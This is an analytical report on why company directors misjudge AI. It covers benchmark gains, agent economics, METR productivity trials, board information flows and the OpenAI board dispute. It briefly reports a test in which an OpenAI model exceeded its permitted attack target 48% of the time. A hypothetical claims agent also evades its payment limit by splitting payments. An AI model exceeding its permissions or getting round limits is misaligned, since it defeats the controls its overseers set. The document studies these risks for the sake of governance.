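Two successive models from one developer show how uneven progress can be. These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that it launched in September 2026:

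| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

An estimate based on the older model would have been badly out of date for AutomationBench and almost exactly right for LifeSciBench. The insurer cannot tell from a general trend which benchmark its claims work resembles, so its staff have to keep a set of past claims with known correct answers and test each new model on them.

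### Why capable agents may earn little

Although AI capability has doubled several times in two years, profits have mostly not followed so far. Only 37% of respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and seven showed no evidence of this as of May 2026.

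The most pessimistic figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which claimed that about 95% of organisations' AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from people at industry conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. The figure excludes benefits that took longer than about six months to appear or that companies did not measure.

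The 95% may also use the wrong denominator. In the report's figures for custom-built AI tools, 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot would be 75%. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report recommended agents that learn as the remedy, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The research dates from the first half of 2025, and by the stale-estimate formula, the best agents' time horizon has since grown by a factor of between 6 and 23. The report provides some evidence that companies expected too much of early pilots, but very little about what a pilot would achieve today.

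An impressive agent can still lose a company money. Suppose a company tries an agent on every project first and pays a freelancer whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the freelancer charges v, this saves money only when each attempt, including checking the work, costs less than p × v. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth $600 on average, and Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of them, so the limit is about $95. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the agent spent the full amount each time, the company would lose about $55 per project before paying anyone to check the work.

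At the same $150, the attempts would break even once the success rate reached 25%. A board that saw only the financial result would not notice the rate rising from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the company would lose money throughout. One more improvement of similar size would then produce a profit. The company could also make a profit sooner by giving the agent only suitable work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

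METR has tried to measure cost and capability together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a job on which people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so some agents that do well on other tests were not worth using for this job at any budget.

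Checking an agent's work can use up the staff time it saves, even when the agent itself costs almost nothing. Suppose an employee of the insurer needs 30 minutes to settle a burst-pipe claim, and the agent settles 85% of such claims correctly. If an employee checks each decision in 10 minutes and redoes the wrong ones, the average claim takes 10 + 0.15 × 30 = 14.5 minutes of staff time, about half the original 30. If checking takes 25 minutes, because the employee has to study the photographs and the policy again, the average is 29.5 minutes and the insurer has saved almost nothing. Even a saving of 15 minutes a claim adds to profit only if the insurer handles more claims with the same staff or spends less on wages.

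Hong and colleagues give further reasons why AI models can score high on tests yet have modest economic effects. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what a job requires. Developers sometimes also train models for the tests. A board that bases its profit forecast on such scores will probably overestimate the return, at least in the short run. But current returns are an equally poor guide to risk, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a company needs to succeed only once, and the rest of the work does not have to meet an employer's standard.

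### The jump in AI's cyber capability in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which specifies the safeguards each capability requires. When experts tested it without the usual safeguards, Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-defended web browsers.

The size of the measured improvement depended on the test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model for this work, had scored 78.5%, and Astra scored 100%, an increase of about a quarter. A director who saw only those scores could underestimate the improvement, because 100% is the highest possible score and both models might have come across some of the older flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version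 from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%, a sevenfold increase. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

The version of the model that OpenAI launched would help customers review and repair code but would not write working attacks. Linford (2026), in *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half*, reports that OpenAI had slowed development and kept the advanced abilities for selected partners. In November, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers only. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. While the restrictions hold, approved defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

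In the NACD survey of June 2026, 43% of directors already named cybersecurity threats among their board's main issues. No one asked them how often an AI model could turn a new flaw into an attack, so we cannot know how far off their estimates would have been. An estimate based on OpenAI's best model that summer would have been too low by a factor of seven by September. Concern about cybersecurity does not prevent an error of this size, which matters because decisions about defence depend on how capable attackers are.

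Suppose that the insurer's board had agreed in June that staff could take 30 days to install an urgent security update. The board would have been assuming that attackers need some weeks to exploit a newly published flaw. After September it should have asked whether that was still true, but under its yearly timetable it would not have done so until the next review. OpenAI's restrictions may delay criminals' access to such a model, but the insurer cannot control how long the delay lasts. OpenAI also warns that its safety checks can stop legitimate tasks, so if the insurer's agent runs on such a model, the company needs someone who can take over a half-finished claim.

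The same launch included evidence that an old estimate of risk can be too high. In a test where GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its usual safeguards, it went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and a model that stays within limits in a test may still exceed them elsewhere. But if the insurer moved its claims agent from Sol to Astra and kept last year's risk assessment, its board might overestimate how often the agent would exceed its permissions and underestimate what an outside attacker could do.

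## Why directors' estimates go wrong

Directors misjudge AI partly because they rely on out-of-date test results, but they can also misjudge it when their information is recent and correct. They may expect too much or too little of an agent, depending on the cause. The relevant experiments mostly involved software developers, consultants and people answering quiz questions. None tested directors, so applying the findings to them takes some judgement.

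### Little contact with strong models

Directors may not have seen what strong models can do. The board member who wrote for ITWeb thinks most directors know AI from slide decks and occasional use of a free chatbot, and cites a deliberately rough estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He estimates that about six billion people have barely used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Another one to two billion use free versions, mostly to search or polish emails, and only about 20 million use the most capable models for serious programming and mathematics. Nobody has counted how many directors are among those 20 million, so the claim about boards is one person's observation.

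Someone who has only used a free chatbot will probably underestimate an agent that can work for hours with software tools. Even people who have used a fairly recent model can underestimate a newer one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to a new use, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

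Directors who have used AI only a little can also overestimate it. A chatbot writes fluently about almost any subject, and a director who asks about an unfamiliar one is unlikely to notice any mistakes.

### The METR developer trial

Heavy users can misjudge AI too. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

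Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this equates to a forecast of 76 minutes, a later estimate of 80 and an actual time of 119.

The developers recorded their own time on each task, and those records contradicted their overall impression. They probably couldn't see the pattern because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. A director who drafts speeches with AI has the same problem, and so does an executive who tells the board how much time AI has saved.

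Experts also made this error. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, even though Becker and colleagues offered them more money for more accurate forecasts.

With only 16 developers, chance could have affected the result. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the lower end of METR's confidence interval, the developers' own estimate was off by 22 percentage points. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* gives a wider range of possible results. If results vary between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeating the trial could plausibly give anything from a 55% saving in time to tasks that take almost three times as long.

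The 2025 slowdown is also an old result. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, while 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true saving could be much larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers did not submit some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. A director who quotes the slowdown as proof that AI doesn't help programmers is probably underestimating AI.

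People's impressions may still be too favourable. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who are more familiar with the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of these questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating. If a chief executive reports that the company's programmers work three times as fast, the board should ask whether the value of their work has risen as much.

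### AI advice and confidence

Directors can also ask an AI system directly, which may make them more confident without making them better informed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six hard questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so following its advice was never a sensible way to save effort.

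One of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Without AI, participants got 28% of the answers right and their average confidence was 29.6. With AI available, they got 10% right and their average confidence was 75.9. They declined to answer 17% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

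The drop in accuracy doesn't apply to directors because the researchers deliberately caused it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice made people more accurate overall, although they often didn't check it enough. Seeing the advice also raised their confidence in AI, even when the researchers randomly chose who saw it.

Losing doubt is more relevant to a board. A director who asks a chatbot how reliable AI claims agents are will get a fluent answer, perhaps based on training data older than those agents, and may then be less willing to admit ignorance in the meeting.

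A chatbot's forecast can also be biased. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecasting share returns gave too much weight to recent performance and were too optimistic. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, better instructions reduced the models' reliance on past returns only modestly. The study tested models that are now old, and it did not test the people who use them. Still, a director who asks a chatbot to project the return on an AI investment should not treat the answer as an independent check on management's optimism.

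### Polished demonstrations

When directors do see an agent at work, they often see it in a demonstration by management or a supplier. The presenter chooses the case, has usually rehearsed it and knows that it worked last time.

A short demonstration is weak evidence of an agent's accuracy, even if it is honest and the cases are chosen at random. An agent that settles 80% of claims correctly has a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting three out of three right, and one that settles 90% correctly has a 73% chance. The board would often see a flawless demonstration from either.

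BCG recommends that chief executives include demonstrations in the training sessions they lead for directors, and that directors visit companies that have built their business around AI. Directors would then see stronger systems, but they would mostly see successes, since a company whose AI project failed is unlikely to invite visitors and a chief executive who wants a budget has a reason to pick the best example. These demonstrations are therefore more likely to correct directors who underestimate what AI can do than those who overestimate its reliability.

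### One task is a poor guide to another

Directors can misjudge AI by assuming that if it does one difficult job well, it can manage a similar one. That inference is reasonable about people but often fails with AI. In 2023, BCG tested consultants with GPT-4 on two kinds of work. Consultants using GPT-4 performed 40% better than those without it on creative product innovation, but 23% worse on business problem solving. A director who had seen only the creative work would have expected GPT-4 to help with the business problem too.

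GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentages don't measure current models. But performance is still uneven. OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs, but according to OpenAI they succeed at launching them only 35% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October 2026 they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

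Generalising from one step of a process to the whole is just as risky. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard study in which Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that developers with AI produced 30% more code, but found no statistically significant increase in finished software. Colleagues still had to review the code, and the average review took 10.5 days instead of seven. The insurer could be similarly disappointed if its agent assesses claims in seconds but the claims then wait a week for an employee's approval.

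### Headlines and the fear of falling behind

Companies have much more reason to publicise AI's successes than its shortcomings. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites the payments company Klarna, which publicised that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents. Klarna later brought human workers back into the process, explaining that AI's speed still needed to be combined with human empathy and service quality. A director who read only the first announcement would expect too much of AI in customer service.

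Such announcements matter more when directors already worry about their competitors. If a rival appears to have cut its costs with AI, directors can imagine the losses from waiting more easily than the losses from a failed project. BCG warns that directors frustrated with the pace of AI adoption may start making decisions for the chief executive.

General optimism may also contribute to these errors. In *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025) surveyed 2,404 people and found that managers were more optimistic on average than employees. Many directors are current or former managers, so the result may well apply to them, but the survey measured general optimism, not beliefs about AI. Optimism also cannot explain why some boards are too cautious.

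### Old failures

Directors can base their estimates of AI on memories of a failed system that is no longer in use. A director whose company abandoned a clumsy chatbot in 2023 may still have that chatbot in mind when management proposes an AI agent.

Qi and Wang review earlier research on this reluctance, known as algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people were especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In an experiment by Filiz and colleagues, about 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance when little was at stake and 51% when the decision was more serious.

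Participants in the film quiz also asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 when nothing depended on the answer. Their caution helped because the advice was wrong. But people seem to become more careful with AI when a decision matters, whether or not the AI is reliable. A board that turns down a good agent because claims are too important may be making the mistake of judging the stakes instead of the agent.

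Experience doesn't necessarily correct directors' mistaken estimates of AI capability, because someone who overrules an AI system often never finds out whether it was right. Qi and Wang, following work by De Véricourt and Gurkan, call this verification bias. They add that people struggle to learn how good AI is when its performance differs so much between tasks and new models arrive every few months.

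### What a wrong estimate costs the insurer

Suppose the home insurer's board has to decide whether the agent may settle claims without a human check. In this invented example, each correct decision saves £40 of staff time and each wrong one costs £200 in overpayments, complaints and repeated work. If the agent is right with probability p, the average gain per claim is

40p − 200(1 − p) = 240p − 200

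The gain is zero when p is 200/240, so using the agent produces a gain only if it settles more than about 83% of claims correctly.

The directors have seen a flawless demonstration and believe the agent is right 90% of the time. At that accuracy, the insurer would earn £16 per claim. The true figure is 80%, so the insurer loses £8 per claim. Over 10,000 claims, the board expects the insurer to gain £160,000, but it loses £80,000.

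Now suppose the directors remember an earlier system that failed. They believe the agent is right 80% of the time, although the true figure is 90%, and they turn it down because they expect it to lose £8 per claim. The insurer forgoes a gain of £16 per claim, or £160,000 over the same 10,000 claims.

With these numbers, underestimating the agent costs twice as much as overestimating it. That would change if some mistakes cost thousands of pounds instead of £200. Overestimating is also easier to discover, because the insurer will see complaints and overpayments, while nothing alerts the board to savings the insurer never made. To find out what it is missing, the insurer could have the agent assess claims that staff settle anyway, without letting it make payments, and compare the results.

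A large error doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If directors estimate 99% and the true figure is 90%, they are right to use the agent, though the profit will be lower than they expect. If they estimate 84% and the true figure is 82%, they are wrong to use it but lose only £3.20 per claim.

A board that looks only at the agent's average accuracy can also miss the option of using it for some claims and not others. If half the claims are simple and the agent gets 90% of those right but only 70% of the difficult ones, its average is 80%, and using it for everything loses £8 per claim. However, it earns £16 on each simple claim and loses £32 on each difficult one, so a board that gave it only the simple half of the 10,000 claims would gain £80,000.

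### Models of delegation under mistaken beliefs

The insurer's board faces a yes-or-no choice about checks, but staff who do check an agent's work must also decide how much time to spend on it. Qi and Wang model a worker who has a fixed number of hours, takes time t₀ to set up each project, lets an AI system attempt it and then spends time t checking and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability

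1 − e^(−αs − t)

where s is the scale of the AI system and α describes how well that scale translates into success at this kind of work. The worker knows s from the model's version or price but has to guess α. Someone who guesses too high will spend too little time checking.

The table applies their formula to invented numbers. The worker has 100 hours, each project takes one hour to set up, and the AI system alone would succeed on 29% of projects.

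| What the worker believes about the AI system alone | Hours spent on each project after setup | Successful projects in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system available | 1.15 | 31.8 |
| It succeeds on 16% (too low) | 0.89 | 37.6 |
| It succeeds on 29% (correct) | 0.61 | 38.2 |
| It succeeds on 50% (too high) | 0 | 29.3 |

A worker who expects too much of AI stops checking its output altogether and completes fewer successful projects than someone without AI, while a worker who expects too little does almost as well as one who judges it correctly. Qi and Wang show that, over a certain range, a larger AI system can make the overconfident worker's results worse, because the worker withdraws effort faster than the system improves.

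In the insurer's example, by contrast, the underestimate did more harm, because the cautious board rejects the agent entirely, while the cautious worker in the table still uses AI but checks it too much. A board that is unsure of its estimate therefore has a reason to start with a checked pilot, which keeps some of the benefit if the agent is good and limits the damage if it isn't.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* also allows for a company whose interests differ from its workers'. In the paper's basic model, workers delegate either all of their tasks or none, so a small change in ability can reverse their choice. Harmful delegation becomes more common when workers overestimate the AI by five percentage points. Underestimating it by the same amount prevents some of the harm but also some of the gains. Both papers are theoretical and concern workers, but boards make the same kind of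 choice when they decide how much human checking to pay for.

### Testing a strong model on familiar work

An ITWeb article recommends giving every director a strong AI model and a real task, such as criticising a board pack or summarising a contract, and claims that an hour of this teaches more than a day of presentations. The exercise would at least replace any impression a director had formed from using a free chatbot.

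Using AI or being trained on it may not make directors' estimates accurate. Developers in METR's study misjudged AI even after using it on their own projects. In BCG's GPT-4 experiment, McGlauflin (2023) reported in Fortune, people who received 30 minutes of training did worse on a business problem than those who received none, because they became overconfident.

Directors would probably learn more from cases where they can check the answer. The insurer's staff could pick ten old claims at random, add a few with forged bills, and ask each director to predict which ones the agent will get wrong. The directors would then compare the agent's decisions with the known outcomes. Having known outcomes addresses the developers' problem, and picking claims at random prevents the presenter from choosing only easy cases.

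Directors can learn from ten claims what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, but ten is far too few to measure its error rate. If the agent's true reliability is 80%, staff would need to test it on about 550 claims to distinguish that from the 83% break-even point with 95% confidence. If its true reliability is 90%, they would need about 80.

### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

A director who never writes an estimate down can easily misremember it as having been right. The usual way to score a written forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened:

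Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Directors cannot expect to improve their score by exaggerating. A director who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best score on average by writing 70%.

Two directors of the insurer might make these forecasts in January for a test in March:

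| Forecast | Director A | Director B | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent settles at least 84% of the test claims correctly | 90% | 40% | No |
| Staff need less than ten minutes to check a claim | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| The agent gets round a payment limit at least once | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| **Brier score** | **0.55** | **0.23** | |

Director A overestimated the quality of the agent's work and underestimated its ability to cause trouble. Director B was less confident throughout and scored better than Director A, but only slightly better than someone who answered 50% every time.

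Evidence that scoring improves people's judgement of AI is limited. In the film quiz, participants with AI available got 17% of answers right when they could win or lose ten cents on each one, compared with 10% when no money was at stake, but their confidence hardly changed. People with the same incentive but no AI got 33% right.

The experts' forecasts in METR's trial show that paying for accuracy cannot make up for missing knowledge. The experts forecast the time needed without AI divided by the time needed with it, and Becker and colleagues offered them $50 × (1 − the squared error). The economists' average forecast would have earned about $18, while a guess that AI would make no difference would have earned almost $49. Each expert made one forecast about an unfamiliar experiment, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have improved after seeing their results.

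A board could check whether its directors' confidence matches their accuracy by asking them to forecast AI test results. Each forecast would have to name the model, the test and the date, and be written down before management presented the result. Five questions a quarter would give each director 20 scores a year. That isn't enough to rank directors whose scores are close, but it should reveal someone who is regularly 90% sure and right only half the time.

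## How information about AI reaches the board and where it is lost

Directors can score their forecasts only against the results they see, and much of a company's information about its AI never reaches them. People leave facts out at every stage between the AI system and the board pack, mostly for lack of time or space, though some executives also omit what would embarrass them. Rare failures and unregistered systems are the most likely to be left out. A board that relies on the usual papers will therefore tend to underestimate risk and overestimate reliability.

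### From the claims agent's log to the board pack

Suppose the home insurer's agent decides 12,000 claims in a quarter. It gets 1,800 of them wrong, and on nine claims it gets round its payment limit by splitting one payment into two. With these invented numbers, the facts might travel like this:

| Stage | What people at this stage could know | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems | The claims agent, a fraud filter inside a supplier's software, chatbots that staff use on their own accounts | The claims agent |
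| Tests and logs | All 12,000 decisions | A check of 300 claims, 45 of them wrong |
| Management's summary | The check, customer complaints, costs | "12,000 claims handled, 85% accurate, payments twice as fast" |
| Risk committee | The summary and 20 minutes to discuss it | "The committee reviewed AI and has no concerns" |
| Full board | One sentence | A decision on whether to give the agent more claims |

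Nobody has to lie for the nine split payments to disappear.

Companies usually draw up the list by asking each department which AI systems it has bought, which misses the tools employees use on their own. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a personal chatbot account has little reason to report it, since they would probably be told to stop. Project NANDA's 2025 report, the source of the disputed 95% failure rate for AI pilots, also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies it surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. The sample was small, but even a much smaller gap would leave many boards with an incomplete list. A board may also underestimate what AI could do for the company if, for example, it doesn't know that claims staff have found a chatbot that halves their paperwork.

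AI inside suppliers' products is harder to spot because a supplier can add it in a routine update, long after the insurer signed the contract. The purchasing department still classifies the product as "document management". The insurer could require suppliers to report such changes and compare its list with invoices and network records, which don't depend on anyone volunteering information.

Testing misses the nine split payments because random samples, though good for measuring common errors, are poor for finding rare ones. A sample of 300 of the 12,000 claims has only about a 20% chance of including any of the nine, and staff would have to check about 2,700 claims to raise that chance to 90%. Searching the payment records for claims with two payments on the same day would find all nine in minutes, but someone would have to think of running that search.

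Management's summary often counts activity, such as claims handled, staff trained and pilots launched. These counts rise as the company uses more AI, even if the agent is getting worse. They are popular because software produces them automatically and nobody has to decide what counts as a failure. They are also rarely embarrassing, which matters to chief executives who expect the board to judge them on the return from AI. "85% accurate" does describe quality, but it sounds less alarming than "1,800 wrong decisions", and directors could not tell from either figure that the agent got round a limit. A more useful summary would describe each of the quarter's worst failures and give the number of times staff overruled the agent.

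If the risk committee passes on only its conclusion, the other directors cannot tell whether it examined the log or merely read management's summary.

Information also becomes outdated before it reaches the board. If the insurer closes its figures four weeks before each quarterly meeting, an incident is on average more than ten weeks old when the board reads about it, and some are 17 weeks old.

Small losses compound across stages. Even if people at each of the first four stages passed on a serious fact 80% of the time, the board would learn of it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

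### How often boards discuss AI

Regular discussion gives directors more chances to notice what is missing. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, more than 62% of directors said their boards set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment*, the consulting firm's 2026 survey of directors and senior executives, found that only 26% made AI a topic at every meeting. The figures are compatible because a board that discusses AI once a year can count towards the 62% but not the 26%.

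Protiviti also found that 63% of boards at organisations with high returns from AI discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% where returns were low. It calls this one of the strongest differences between boards. Frequent discussion may help, but companies with several profitable AI systems also have more to discuss, and people like to report successes. A board could also discuss AI at every meeting while receiving only counts of activity.

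Other business takes up much of the board's time. Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* summarises a 2026 report by Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers. In its survey of directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 86% of directors said that overly rigid or inconsistent processes had led to delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the previous six months. A director who remembered just one late decision could agree with that statement, so the figure is better evidence that irritation is widespread than that failure is.

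In the same survey, 41% said their board spent at least half its meeting time reviewing past performance instead of planning ahead. Board Intelligence treats this as a shortcoming. For AI risk, reviewing last quarter's sales figures won't help, but last quarter's incidents are among the best evidence a board can have about the next quarter.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

An unusually detailed public record of information failing to reach a board comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former directors and executives gave sworn evidence about 2022 and 2023, when the board of a non-profit oversaw the business that made ChatGPT. (OpenAI has since changed its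 structure.)

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, testified at the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with directors (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

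Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after these events, answered this before the trial. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair explanation of why management might not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. It also shows the weakness of a rule that management must tell the board about new models, since the rule would not cover an old model that millions of people were about to use in a new way.

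The directors' other complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed potentially risky models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of the model without that approval, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

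Directors allegedly received wrong information about the three additions and none about the Indian test. Microsoft, a partner, ran that test, so the directors depended on Altman to tell them about it, much as the insurer's board depends on management to tell it about suppliers. How serious his silence was depends on when he learned of the test, which is not clear from either account.

A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version released in November 2023. Toner testified that the model had not gone through the committee and that Altman had told the board it didn't need to. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

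David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert paid by Musk's side. He said that if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said that none was required, a board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra notes that his opinion rested on assumed facts. By the same reasoning, the insurer's board could not accept an agent skipping a required check, even if the agent happened to pay the right amount.

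Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman said. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her explanation that directors relied mainly on the information they received to oversee the business. Toner had made similar accusations in a podcast two years before the trial, according to Fortune (2024).

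### The dismissal of Sam Altman and its reversal

In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, took his concerns about Altman to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he said he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

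The directors had bypassed a chief executive they distrusted, but they then relied on a memo that nobody had checked. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with the other people he named. He said under oath that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety committee. In 2023 he had believed he knew Altman's position on the review, but his knowledge was second-hand. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he remembered no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people in the memo.

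OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in a video call on Friday 17 November 2023 and announced that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman and Greg Brockman. On the following Tuesday Altman got his job back, and Helen Toner and two other directors left the board.

Two of the people who had supplied the case against Altman also criticised how the board acted on it. Murati wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that they had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever said the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience as board members. He had seriously misjudged the company he helped to found, expecting employees not to feel strongly either way.

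### Altman's account, the outside review and the verdict

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*). When Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues who had called him dishonest, Altman said he disagreed with them. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (Piedmont Exedra). He also complained that the directors had told him only that he was not consistently candid and had refused to say why (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

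The directors were surprised to discover that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. He said he had owned it temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. In at least one other case, the board did get the facts it needed. Altman and Brockman had invested in Helion, an energy company that OpenAI was considering a large deal with. The board knew about their investments, and the two men did not vote on the deal, although Zilis still thought it was a strange bet.

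Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Altman was defending his reputation and his job. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, and Murati and Sutskever now run rival companies, though Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The strongest testimony is that directors did not know about ChatGPT's launch. Two of them confirmed this, and OpenAI defended the decision in its published reply without denying their account. It is much harder to establish whether Altman meant to mislead anyone.

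Taylor and Summers had already hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and criticised the directors for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

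This is consistent with Toner's testimony if she objected to what Altman told the board about safety checks, not to the danger of a particular product. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, and Zilis testified that her biggest worry was that the investigators had not told the public what had really happened. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

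On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance meant to sabotage a competitor. Musk said he would appeal.

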